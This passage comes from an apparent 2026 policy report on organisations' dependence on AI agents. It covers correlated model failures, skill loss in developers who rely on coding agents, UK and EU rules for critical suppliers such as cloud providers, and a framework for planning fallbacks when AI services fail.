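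Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with the two most capable models, but not consistently. The most reliable remedy was both to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any part of it. Anthropic supported the research, which studied only Anthropic's models and used one of them to label the transcripts. Favourable bias is less of a concern because the result for its most capable model was unflattering.

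Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that work for different people and share something limited. They ran 77 scenarios with up to five models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen family, and compared separate agents that could message each other with one agent acting for everyone. The results for Claude Opus 5 were typical:

| What the agents shared | Separate agents | One agent for everyone | What helped the separate agents |
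|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 30% of the best possible result | 64% | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value |
| A queue for merging code before a release | 81% of the best possible result | 92% | Telling every agent the order of priority |
| A clinic's calendar | 70% of urgent cases handled | 84% | Stricter booking instructions |
| A group order or booking | About half the coordinator's success rate | About twice the team's | Blocking checkout until an agent has read its messages |

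With the shared computing budget, agents became passive as the group grew. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. In the clinic, bookings often failed for reasons other than missing information. When the facts arrived over several calls, some agent had all the facts about the patient's urgency by the end in 80% of the cases Opus 5 failed to book. With explicit instructions, the separate agents handled 95% of cases, more than the single agent had handled without those instructions.

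A lead agent helped with the computing budget, where nobody was setting priorities. It did not help with group orders, where agents checked out before reading a message someone had already sent. Letting only the lead check out worked no better than running the task again. A lead also creates a single point of failure. If it misreads the goal, or an attacker takes it over through prompt injection, the error spreads to the agents it directs.

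### Do quiz errors predict real failures?

A quiz gives a model one attempt at a question with one right answer, but an agent can run its code, read the error message and try again. It will therefore correct many mistakes that would count against it in a quiz. On this view, the 60% agreement on Helm is weak evidence of whether two agents would break the same payment system.

The objection is right that the 60% figure doesn't belong in the formula for joint downtime and doesn't show that two agents share 60% of their failures. It is less convincing as a reason to expect agents to fail independently. Knight and Leveson suggested in 1986 that testing removes the mistakes that are easy to see, and that the ones left may be those that different programmers share. About half of the faults that survived their acceptance tests appeared in more than one program. The agents that Ron and colleagues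 tested could use tools and correct themselves, and their programs still failed together. But a contest problem or a small missile program has a precise specification, while much real work depends on old documentation, unclear requests and other people's systems. None of these experiments measured which security flaws different models miss.

Better evidence would come from giving two deployed agents the same real tasks, with only one of them allowed to change anything. Researchers would then have to determine independently which results were wrong, using later outages, reversed changes or careful human review, because comparing the agents' answers would not reveal mistakes they share. For security reviews, researchers could plant known flaws. If one agent misses 40 of 200 flaws and the other misses 30, they should have 6 misses in common if their errors are independent. If they have 20 in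 common, then 10% of the flaws get past both agents instead of 3%. Sorting the flaws by type and difficulty would show how much of the excess in shared misses comes from hard cases and how much from the models' similarity.

A test of whether different models make the same mistakes should cover the whole agent, including its documents, tools and instructions. Two unrelated models that read the same outdated wiki page, like the one behind an Amazon incident in March, could give the same bad advice.

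Experiments can quickly detect strong dependence between two agents' failures. If each agent fails on 1% of tasks and the failures are independent, both should fail on about one task in 10,000, so 40 joint failures in 10,000 tasks would show that the failures are dependent. Proving that joint failures are extremely rare is much harder. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical software needs. Regulators look for no more than about one failure in a billion hours for critical systems in airliners, and a single test system would need more than 100,000 years to run that long.

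## Whether people can take over when agents are unavailable

If every model an organisation can use is down, or all of them make the same mistake, its staff have to do the work themselves. How well they manage depends on how recently they practised it and how much they know about software they didn't write.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic account of this problem, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process "may expand rather than eliminate problems with the human operator". Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator whatever they cannot automate, which is usually the hardest part. The operator watches the process and steps in when something abnormal happens. But operators used to learn how a plant behaves by running it, and automation takes away that practice. When they step in, they also lack the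 current picture of the plant they would have had from running it by hand.

The loss of manual skill can take a generation to appear. The first operators of automated plants had once run them manually, but their successors would not have that experience. Bainbridge concluded that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. Software may be at an early stage of this process, since most experienced engineers in 2026 learned to program before coding agents existed.

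Software engineers may have trouble taking over from agents for two reasons. They may have lost, or never acquired, the general skill of finding and fixing faults, or they may have that skill but not know the particular program an agent wrote. A skilled engineer can learn an unfamiliar program in days or weeks, while someone who never learned to debug needs much longer.

### What developers learn and understand

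*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how well engineers learn a new skill with and without AI. The 52 participants, mostly junior engineers, had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations, according to Anthropic, which published the trial and sells coding agents. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which most resemble what an engineer has to do when an agent's code breaks and the agent is unavailable. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

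Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the writing | 4 | 35% |
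| Relied on it to check and debug their code | 4 | 24% |

The people who asked only about concepts were also the second-fastest group, so learning did not slow them down much. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the better engineers may have been the ones who asked better questions.

*(Im)Paired Programming*, by Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), is the trial that most resembles an outage. In it, 54 computer science students built a variant of noughts and crosses. One group used an agent that edited their files, and the other used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines. The students then answered questions about their own code and had 20 minutes to extend it without the agent. Agent users understood their code less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations, but extended it about as successfully because the agent had left them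 with more complete programs. When the analysis adjusted for the quality of the first program, the chatbot group did better at extending it.

A company that lost its agents might therefore be left with good code that its staff know poorly. More careful review seems to help, but only partly. Agent users who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, while those who accepted them automatically averaged 62%. The careful reviewers had also scored higher on a test of background knowledge, and they still fell short of the chatbot group's average.

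*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) found a smaller loss. Each of the 35 participants, a mix of students, academics and professional developers, wrote one short Java method by hand and another with an AI chatbot. The researchers then planted errors in both, and in a third method the participant had never seen. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in their own code, 80% in the AI-assisted code and 66.9% in the unseen code. The same people worked under all three conditions, so differences in ability between participants do not explain the result.

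The chatbot saved participants about ten minutes of programming. They later spent only half a minute longer searching for errors, but they found fewer. Those who copied most of the chatbot's code and pasted in the task description did worse. Participants searched single methods they had finished shortly before, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well someone would know a large system six months later.

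Working code is weak evidence that the developer understands it. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) watched ten experienced developers use GitHub Copilot on an unfamiliar codebase. One passed most of the tests but could not explain the solution, while another passed few but explained their solution well.

None of these trials followed developers for months, so they do not show that experienced engineers lose skills they already have. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) makes this point about Shen and Tamkin's trial. Evidence from outside software is mixed. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises an earlier trial of about 1,000 high-school students, in which those with GPT-4 did 48% better in maths practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. But Wu's *AIDA* (2026) cites a study in which customer-support staff who had used an AI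 assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down. The support staff may have learned good answers they could reuse, while the students may have missed practice they needed.

A company cannot tell from its own records which pattern applies to its engineers. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study using logic puzzles, found that people performed better with AI than they did afterwards without it. Similarly, a record of fast repairs with agents does not show how quickly staff could make them alone.

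### When access stopped suddenly

Comparing developers who use AI with those who don't is misleading, because the two groups differ in skill, enthusiasm and type of work. A sudden loss of access affects all users at once, whatever their reasons for using the tool, so researchers compare how the affected group changes with how a similar group that kept access changes. If output falls by 10% among Italian developers who lost access and by 4% among French developers who kept it, the loss accounts for about 6 percentage points, provided output in both countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) uses ChatGPT outages in a related way to estimate how submitting AI-written solutions affects students' later grades.

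Italy offers a historical case because its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in April 2023. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal and found that the ban cut Italian developers' productivity by 6.4%, with less experienced developers losing the most. But *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) found no overall effect on experienced developers in the first four working days, and less experienced ones became about 10% more likely to produce something on a given day.

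Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short to capture the effect, which is reasonable because software projects take weeks. The result also depends on the measure used. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an earlier version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper, reported a two-day drop in software releases. Italy's ban also removed a chatbot far weaker than today's agents. Other AI tools, including GitHub Copilot, still worked, and Italians could reach ChatGPT through a foreign connection.

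*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compares 297 developers who had used Claude Fable 5, which was suspended in June 2026, with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. During the suspension, about three quarters of the Fable 5 users' pull requests named Opus 4.8. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, but the margin of error includes zero. The developers opened 4.8 pull requests per day before Fable 5's release and 5.0 per day during its suspension.

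The earlier estimate of eight lost working days, based on benchmark scores, therefore looks too high for ordinary work. But merging is a weak measure of quality, because authors merged 95% of a sample of these changes themselves. The developers also still had a capable agent, so Hua's study tests what happens when one model replaces another, not how people manage without AI.

Wu's study of AI outages from January 2025 to October 2026 looks at developers who write automated trading programs for the Ethereum blockchain. The blockchain publicly records both new programs and trades, so Wu could study building software separately from running it. On the day of an eight-hour AI outage, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to 67% of its usual level. Over the next three days, it was 82%, 66% and 123% of that level. The four-day total was about 15% below normal.

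Programs already in use kept trading at their normal rate. The same operators did not release fewer programs of other kinds, so a general blockchain problem is an unlikely explanation. Wu could not see which AI service each developer used or whether the developer switched to another.

A fall like this does not prove lasting dependence. A developer whose agent will probably return by the afternoon may wait because waiting is easier than writing the code by hand, but might go back to manual work if the outage lasted a month. The rise on the last day fits this explanation, though it could be due to chance. Conversely, output can hold up in a short outage because developers release work they had already finished. To show lasting dependence, researchers would have to observe people working without AI until waiting no longer made sense, and compare their work with how they worked before they had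 AI.

### Three hours and three weeks without agents

*Queue & AI* (2026) argues that responding to incidents draws on the same limited human attention as reviewing code. Suppose a company's agents write 10,000 lines of code a day and its staff can review 1,000. The company releases all 10,000, relying on automatic tests for the other 9,000. After a year of 250 working days, it has 2.5 million new lines, of which people have read 250,000.

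If access then stops for three hours of an eight-hour day, the agents write about 3,750 fewer lines that day, which they can make up later. The company's existing software keeps running unless it calls a model itself. The danger is that something else breaks during those hours. If faults are equally likely anywhere in the new code, a fault there has a 90% chance of being in code nobody has read.

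Oertel and colleagues estimated that participants took 87 seconds to find an error in code they had not seen before, about 2.7 times the 32.5 seconds they took in their own code. At that ratio, a repair that would take one hour in an engineer's own code would take about 2 hours and 40 minutes in unseen code, nearly the whole outage. Rollback requires no understanding of the code, but it helps only if a recent change caused the fault.

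In three weeks, or 15 working days, the agents would have written 150,000 lines of code. Staff could read only 15,000 of the 2.25 million unread lines in that time, so they could not clear the backlog. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Chen and Stratton's study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, suggests that the loss of finished software would be smaller than the loss of code. It found that successive AI tools raised the number of code changes by 180% in total but releases by only 30%. If developers returned to their earlier pace, changes would fall by 64% and releases by 23%.

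Urgent work is harder to postpone. Suppose the company has ten engineers, who together have 50 working days a week, and 12 urgent repairs arrive each week. If each repair takes five days in unfamiliar code, they finish ten a week and are six behind after three weeks. If they learn the code well enough to cut a repair to four days, they can finish 12.5 a week and the backlog stops growing. Staff have time to learn the code during a long loss of access, but not during a three-hour outage.

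| Task | Agents gone for three hours | Agents gone for three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Writing new features | Can wait | Can usually wait, at a commercial cost |
| Searching old code for flaws | Can wait | Can usually wait |
| Installing routine security updates | Can wait | Cannot wait |
| Making changes with a legal deadline | Can usually wait | Often cannot wait |
| Fixing a flaw that attackers are using | Cannot wait | Cannot wait |
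| Restoring a failed service | Cannot wait | Cannot wait |
| Sorting security alerts | Cannot wait | Cannot wait |

Staff may also keep the skill but be too few to match an agent's volume, and drills can reveal that shortage too.

### The comparison with compilers

One reply to these worries is that programmers have always relied on tools they could not replace. Hardly anyone could translate a modern program into processor instructions by hand, as a compiler does, and few people consider this a weakness. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) found fewer failures in agent-written versions of existing programs than in the originals, and suggests that people could likewise maintain software without knowing how it works inside. If so, the gaps in understanding found in the trials would matter less. But the agents in the study were "in the hands of an experienced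 programmer", so the results do not show that such experience has become unnecessary.

The comparison holds for finished software. A compiled program runs without its compiler, and the trading programs in Wu's study ran without the AI services that may have helped write them. The comparison also shows that forgetting an old skill can be harmless when the tool that replaced it is dependable and always available.

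Most agents are less available than compilers. A compiler usually runs on the company's own machines, so a supplier's outage cannot stop it, and an old copy keeps working. An open-weight model on the company's own hardware is nearly as available, but a rented agent is not.

Programmers who use a compiler also keep the source code, which defines precisely what the program should do, and they can compile it again. With an agent, they usually keep the code it produced, but their original request left many decisions open, so repeating it may produce a different program. If the agent becomes unavailable, the only complete description of the software may be code that nobody on the staff has read.

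A company can narrow this difference by writing and maintaining detailed specifications and tests. Engineers would still have to check the agent's work more closely than a compiler's. The agents that Ron and colleagues tested had a precise specification, and several still made the same mistake about circles.

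## Supervising shared suppliers: the UK critical third parties regime and the EU's DORA

Since 2025, laws in the UK and the EU have let financial regulators inspect the data centres of suppliers they consider critical and find out how many banks rely on them. A bank cannot do either itself, but it can practise working without an agent, and it must still plan for a supplier's failure.

### How the UK chooses suppliers

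Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, as amended in 2023, the Treasury may designate a supplier as a critical third party only if it believes that a failure in the supplier's services "could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system". It must consider how much essential activities depend on those services, and how many and what kinds of financial firms use them. It must also consult the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and give the supplier a chance to object. The Treasury generally acts on these regulators' recommendation but does not have to, and it can later remove a designation, according to the FCA's *Critical third parties*.

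The act does not mention substitutability, but the regulators consider it when deciding which suppliers to recommend for designation, according to Mondaq's *Operational Resilience*. This weakens the case for designating a supplier that many banks use but could replace within an hour.

The UK rules took effect in January 2025, but the first designations did not apply until 13 July 2026. The government press release *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* named four cloud businesses: Amazon Web Services EMEA, Google Cloud EMEA, Microsoft Ireland Operations and Oracle Corporation UK. *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Treasury had found that more than 65% of UK organisations relied on these four.

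The Treasury named five more critical third parties on 17 November, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026). BlackRock runs Aladdin, a platform that other investment firms use to manage their holdings. Bloomberg supplies market data, Broadridge processes trades, and Bottomline and Form3 provide payment technology. Form3 runs its service on several clouds at once, so one critical third party may depend on others. The government expects the total number of designations to stay small.

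### What a designated supplier must do

The PRA Rulebook's *Critical Third Parties* sets out the duties. Most apply only to "systemic" services, those whose failure could threaten the financial system.

| Duty | What the supplier must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Report to regulators on its own compliance | Within three months of designation, then every year |
| Mapping | Record the people, technology and subcontractors behind each service, and the links between them | Within 12 months, then regular updates |
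| Scenario testing | Test whether it can limit disruption in a severe but plausible event | Regularly |
| Incident exercise | Rehearse its incident plan with a representative sample of customers | Within 12 months, then at least every two years |
| Incident reporting | Tell regulators and affected firms what failed and how long recovery should take, then report the root causes | As soon as practicable, with updates and a final report |
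| Information sharing | Give customers its test results, a redacted self-assessment and the longest or largest disruption it considers tolerable | Continuously |

Suppose a bank can manage for eight hours without a service, and its supplier considers twelve hours of disruption tolerable. Once the supplier shares that figure, the bank knows it needs a fallback ready within eight hours, even if the supplier meets its own target. The cloud companies have until July 2027 to finish their first maps and exercises, so it is too early to judge how well these duties work.

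Some of the rules would apply directly to agents. A supplier must assess, test and approve each change to a systemic service before making it. If Amazon let an agent like Kiro change such a service, the agent's changes would need the same checks as an engineer's. The definition of disruption also includes a decline in quality, so in principle it covers silent degradation, although a supplier can report only a decline it has noticed.

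### Do the rules reach AI models?

None of the nine suppliers is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop models as well as running clouds, but the Treasury designated particular companies within those groups, and regulators oversee only the systemic services those companies provide to the financial sector.

When a British bank buys access to Claude through Amazon's cloud, the UK regime's rules apply only if that service is systemic, alone or together with Amazon's other services. Designating a cloud company therefore does not automatically bring every model it sells under supervision. If the bank buys access directly from Anthropic, the regime places no duties on Anthropic.

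Even when a model service is systemic, the main duties fall on the cloud company. Anthropic would probably count as a "key nth-party provider", a subcontractor essential to the service. Amazon would then have to take reasonable steps to ensure that Anthropic cooperated and gave regulators the information they needed. The rules would also cover a model that no bank had bought if Amazon used it to run a systemic storage or payment service, and Amazon would have to include the model in its map of that service.

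The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, has included advanced AI developers among the suppliers that concern it. According to UK Finance (2026), the industry's trade body, the committee warned in July that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt several firms at once. Anthropic's customers had been through such a shutdown the month before. In November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) added that advances in AI were connecting financial firms more closely through common technologies and providers. Whether any AI developer already meets the legal test depends on what banks use its models for.

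### What the 2026 survey found

The best evidence on this comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the FCA and published in October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, including banks, insurers and investment companies, and 105 of them completed the full version, which included questions about agents.

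Third-party AI accounted for 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms, up from 35% in 2024 (Wraight, 2026). "High materiality" is the firms' own rating of a system's importance, and "third-party" means that an outside supplier provided the implementation. Generative AI made up only 56% of all the systems reported, so a third-party system could be a conventional fraud detector. The 53% figure therefore does not mean that half of the most important AI at these firms runs on models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

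High-materiality systems were only about 7% of the total. Systems that were both third-party and highly material therefore made up about 3.7% of all AI systems in the survey (0.53 × 7%), down from 5.6% in 2024 (0.35 × 16%). Their share fell because firms reported many more systems of lower materiality, but their number rose by at least half. Part of that increase may reflect a larger sample, since the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) covered only 118 firms. Ten firms reported 43% of all the systems in the 2026 survey, so a few large institutions strongly influence the results.

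The answers about agents suggest limited dependence so far. Of the 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Coding and office productivity were the most common uses. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive tasks such as making payments or executing trades. Losing a model supplier today would probably slow a bank's programmers before it stopped customers from paying their bills. The disruption could be more serious if the bank needed an agent for an urgent software repair.

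On these figures, a model developer would probably be hard to designate now. But the survey had no question about how long an important service could continue without its AI system, so it does not rule out that a few agents are already essential to such services.

Its results on oversight are a better argument for designation. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. Part of the problem, according to Reed and colleagues, is that developers may keep what they know about risks confidential, and that some risks appear only when technology from several suppliers interacts. A duty to share information helps with the confidential risks, but finding the others requires testing the combined system.

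The three largest cloud suppliers also accounted for more of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, with 79% of the total. In 2024, the share was 73% for the three largest cloud suppliers and 44% for the three largest model suppliers, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024). The higher concentration among cloud suppliers supports the Treasury's decision to start with them, since a bank's second model supplier may well run on the same cloud as its first.

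### The EU's 19 providers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. Under it, the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets jointly decide which technology suppliers are critical. They consider how a supplier's failure would affect the financial system, how important its customers are, how much those customers' critical functions rely on it, and how hard it would be to replace.

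Every financial firm under DORA must keep a register of its technology contracts. The authorities combine these registers to find shared suppliers and see how many firms rely on each one.

In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 providers. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg, the London Stock Exchange Group, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services among them. The others include Oracle, SAP, Accenture and the data-centre company Equinix. As in the UK, none of the 19 is a specialist AI developer. DORA's definition of a technology service is broad enough to include access to an AI model, so the authorities could designate a developer that met their criteria.

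A cloud company's designation covers its AI services more readily under DORA than under the UK rules. EU overseers focus on services that support customers' critical or important functions, but can look at others where the risks require it. That focus would include a model that a bank uses through a designated cloud to screen payments, but usually not one that summarises meetings.

One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each provider. It can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes, and the provider has 60 days to either agree to follow the recommendations or explain why it won't. If a provider refuses to hand over information or admit inspectors, the authority can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months. A provider with $36.5 billion in annual turnover would face up to $1 million a day, or about $180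 million in total. As a last resort, national regulators can make banks suspend or end their use of a provider.

UK and EU regulators have agreed to cooperate, according to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*. The agreement matters because both now oversee Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle and Bloomberg.

### Can regulators keep a service running?

DORA gives the EU authorities no power to order a provider to continue a service. Read literally, the 2000 act may give British regulators that power, because it lets them direct a critical third party to "do anything specified in the direction" if they think it necessary for their objectives.

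Such an order could not repair a failed data centre or give a supplier computing capacity it lacks. A direction to Amazon to keep offering Claude would not oblige Anthropic to supply it. The act protects a supplier from claims for damages when it follows a direction meant to protect financial stability, but it would not protect an American company from criminal penalties in the United States. In June, Anthropic would have had to defy the US Commerce Department to obey a British order to keep Fable 5 available.

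British regulators can also ban a supplier from serving financial firms, but only if the ban would not threaten financial stability. They are therefore least able to ban the suppliers that banks would find hardest to replace.

Neither regime can create a substitute supplier. The UK rules require a supplier to plan for ending a systemic service in an orderly way and, where applicable, transferring it to another supplier. A transfer works only if the other supplier has the capacity to take over the service, and it needs more time than the 90 minutes Anthropic had in June.

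### Rules outside finance

The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, which includes cloud services and data centres. An AI system that controls a data centre's fire alarms is high-risk, for example. The act's recitals exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity, so an agent that sorts security alerts would not be a safety component, even if the security team could not work without it. An agent that writes a cloud company's code would not usually be one either.

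Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight and make the systems robust, which may involve a backup. The EU has deferred these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. They concern whether a system is safe to use and do not guarantee that it stays available.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the AI Act, including reporting serious incidents, such as a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The September outages would not have qualified on that ground because engineers fixed them within hours.

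The UK government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to update security rules for sectors such as energy, transport, health and water. As introduced, the bill extends those rules to large data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' computer systems, and lets regulators designate critical suppliers. It also requires an initial report of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. The bill has no separate category for AI models, but a model developer that supplied an essential service could qualify as a critical supplier.

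US rules vary by sector. Banking regulators can examine companies that perform certain services for banks, and those companies must warn affected banks about a computer incident that has seriously disrupted a service for four hours or more, or is likely to. Claude's main outage on 3 September lasted just under three hours, so it would probably not have required a warning even if banks had been using Claude for a covered service. Mandatory security standards apply to the companies that run the electricity grid, which must manage the risks from their suppliers. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US regulators, has warned that some critical third-party services are hard to replace, according to PYMNTS's *Financial Stability Council Trains Its Lens on Cyberattacks and AI*.

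No government appears to have designated an AI model or agent as critical infrastructure in its own right. The UK came closest in 2024, when it gave data centres that status. The designation can cover a data centre that runs an AI model, but not the model itself.

### Should regulators designate an AI developer?

A designated developer would have to disclose dependencies that customers now struggle to discover. If Anthropic had been a critical third party and Claude had counted as a systemic service, Anthropic's map of its dependencies would have included the computers it rents from SpaceX. It would also have had to explain the root causes of the September outages to regulators and affected financial firms. They could then have checked whether Claude and Grok failed together because of a fault in Memphis. Other customers would still have had to rely on public statements.

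Common standards could also save work. If a hundred banks each send a developer their own questionnaire, they will mostly receive similar assurances. A regulator can demand the evidence once and compare it with evidence from other suppliers. UK Finance (2023) welcomed minimum resilience standards partly for this reason, but wanted them to fit the existing rules and warned that designation could have unintended consequences.

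Joint exercises could reveal problems that no bank can find alone. Suppose 100 banks use the same model supplier and the same backup, which has spare capacity for 20 of them. If each bank tests its failover on a different day, all 100 tests succeed. But if the supplier failed, 80 banks would have no working backup. The incident exercises in the UK rules would not necessarily reveal this, because they involve only a sample of customers and focus on the supplier's response plan. Regulators would have to design an exercise in which many firms switch at once. The Bank of England is considering AI scenarios that involve simultaneous disruption at several firms, according to UK Finance.

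One argument against designation is that it could entrench large suppliers, because banks may treat it as a mark of quality. The UK rules forbid a supplier from suggesting that designation means official approval or gives its customers an advantage. But this restricts only what suppliers say, and a bank's risk committee may still find it easier to approve a supplier that regulators already examine.

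Compliance costs could also favour large suppliers. A cost of £10 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a developer earning £10 billion, but 10% for one earning £100 million. This objection is weaker while regulators designate only a few very large companies. It would become more serious if a small developer supplied something that many banks could not replace, or if developers responded to the rules by keeping their newest models from British banks.

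Critics also worry that investors might assume the government would rescue a designated developer, and that banks might then spend less on their own fallbacks. The UK regime does not promise a rescue, and it leaves financial firms responsible for managing their suppliers. That may not convince anyone if the developer has become too important to lose, but in that case the expectation of a rescue would come mainly from firms' dependence on the developer, and designation would add little to it.

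The pace of change is a harder problem. A newly designated supplier has a year to complete its first map, which suits data centres and long-term contracts better than models. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and was running Fable 5.1 by early September. Regulators would need updates whenever a developer changed a model, its computing supplier or the safeguards that filter requests.

Regulators can get some of the benefits of designation without designating a supplier. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* describes an industry group, the AI Consortium, that is studying the concentration of model suppliers. The Bank also expects important technology suppliers to be resilient even if the Treasury has not designated them. But it can enforce this only through the banks that buy from them, and even a large bank may struggle to make an AI developer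 reveal where its models run.

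## Designing fallbacks: the AI Resilience Framework

Regulators can make a supplier disclose its weaknesses, but each customer still needs its own plan in case the supplier fails. In *The AI Resilience Gap* (July 2026), Jonathan Shelby of the University of Oxford proposed the AI Resilience Framework, a method for making such plans. He wrote it for financial firms, though most of it would work for any organisation.

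Most AI rules and standards concern whether a system is safe, fair, accurate and well documented. Shelby argues that a system can meet all of these standards and still be a serious liability if nothing can replace it. In one of his examples, a firm replaces its fixed rules for monitoring payments with an AI model and then retires the rules. Even if the model is more accurate, the firm can no longer monitor payments without it. Usually one department checks whether a model meets the standards and another handles fallbacks, so a model may pass a thorough fairness review without anyone planning for its loss.

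For infrastructure, Thapa and colleagues define trustworthiness more broadly. Operators must also be able to limit what an AI system does and recover from its failures, even in an emergency with incomplete information. This definition closes Shelby's gap in principle, but someone still has to build the fallback.

### Why uptime checks miss silent degradation

An uptime check sends a service a request and records whether the service answers. A degraded agent passes because it still answers on time and in the right format. Shelby describes a model that scores credit applications while the lender gradually moves into a new group of customers. The model's decisions get worse, but the service stays up and never exceeds a downtime limit.

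Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults from August and September 2025. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, then 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic's tests missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

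Anthropic promised to test quality continuously on its live systems, but quality dropped again the next spring, this time because of the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the drop to three changes made between 4 March and 16 April 2026. One was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for an hour. A bug made it clear the reasoning on every later turn, so the agent kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of testing, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Users' complaints exposed the problems in both years.

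These faults affected some routes to the models more than others. In 2025, misrouting on Amazon's cloud peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and in 2026 Anthropic's API was unaffected. A customer who regularly sent the same test tasks by two routes might therefore have noticed a difference. A second host was useless when the government withdrew Fable 5, but it can help customers detect and get around this kind of failure.

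### The framework's five steps

The first step is to list every AI component behind each important service, including the software around each model and any components inside products the firm buys. *Harness Resilience* (2026) argues that a coding agent's usefulness increasingly depends on its tools, permissions, memory and connections to other systems, so a replacement model without them may be of little use. Even finding the models can take work. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examined 3,931 changes on GitHub that appeared to replace models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In 94% of these changes, developers had to edit source code because it named the model directly, and in 26% they had to edit the name in three or more files.

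The second step sorts the components by how much an important service depends on them and by what could replace them. Shelby calls a component substitutable if another model or supplier could take over in acceptable time, degradable if the service could fall back on simpler software or manual work, and irreducible if it has no workable replacement.

| | Substitutable | Degradable | Irreducible |
|---|---|---|---|
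| High criticality | Tier 2: rehearse the fallback | Tier 2: rehearse the fallback | Tier 1: inform the board, plan an exit and try to make it replaceable |
| Low criticality | Tier 4: ordinary monitoring | Probably Tier 4 | Tier 3: contain it and check that it does not become critical |

Shelby's summary of the tiers leaves out components that are degradable but not critical, and Tier 4 seems the natural place for them. Guidance for bank examiners from the OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, supports his emphasis on consequences. The OCC notes that a simple agent with permission to start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

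In the third step, the firm sets an impact tolerance for wrong output as well as for downtime. It decides in advance how inaccurate an agent may become before staff treat it as failed, and it tests the agent often enough to notice when it reaches that point.

The fourth step is to give every component above Tier 4 a fallback. Shelby's main rule is that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". He calls a fallback fictional if a company plans to transfer customer calls to its staff when a chatbot fails, but has since cut those staff. The research on automation suggests that people also need enough recent practice to do the work.

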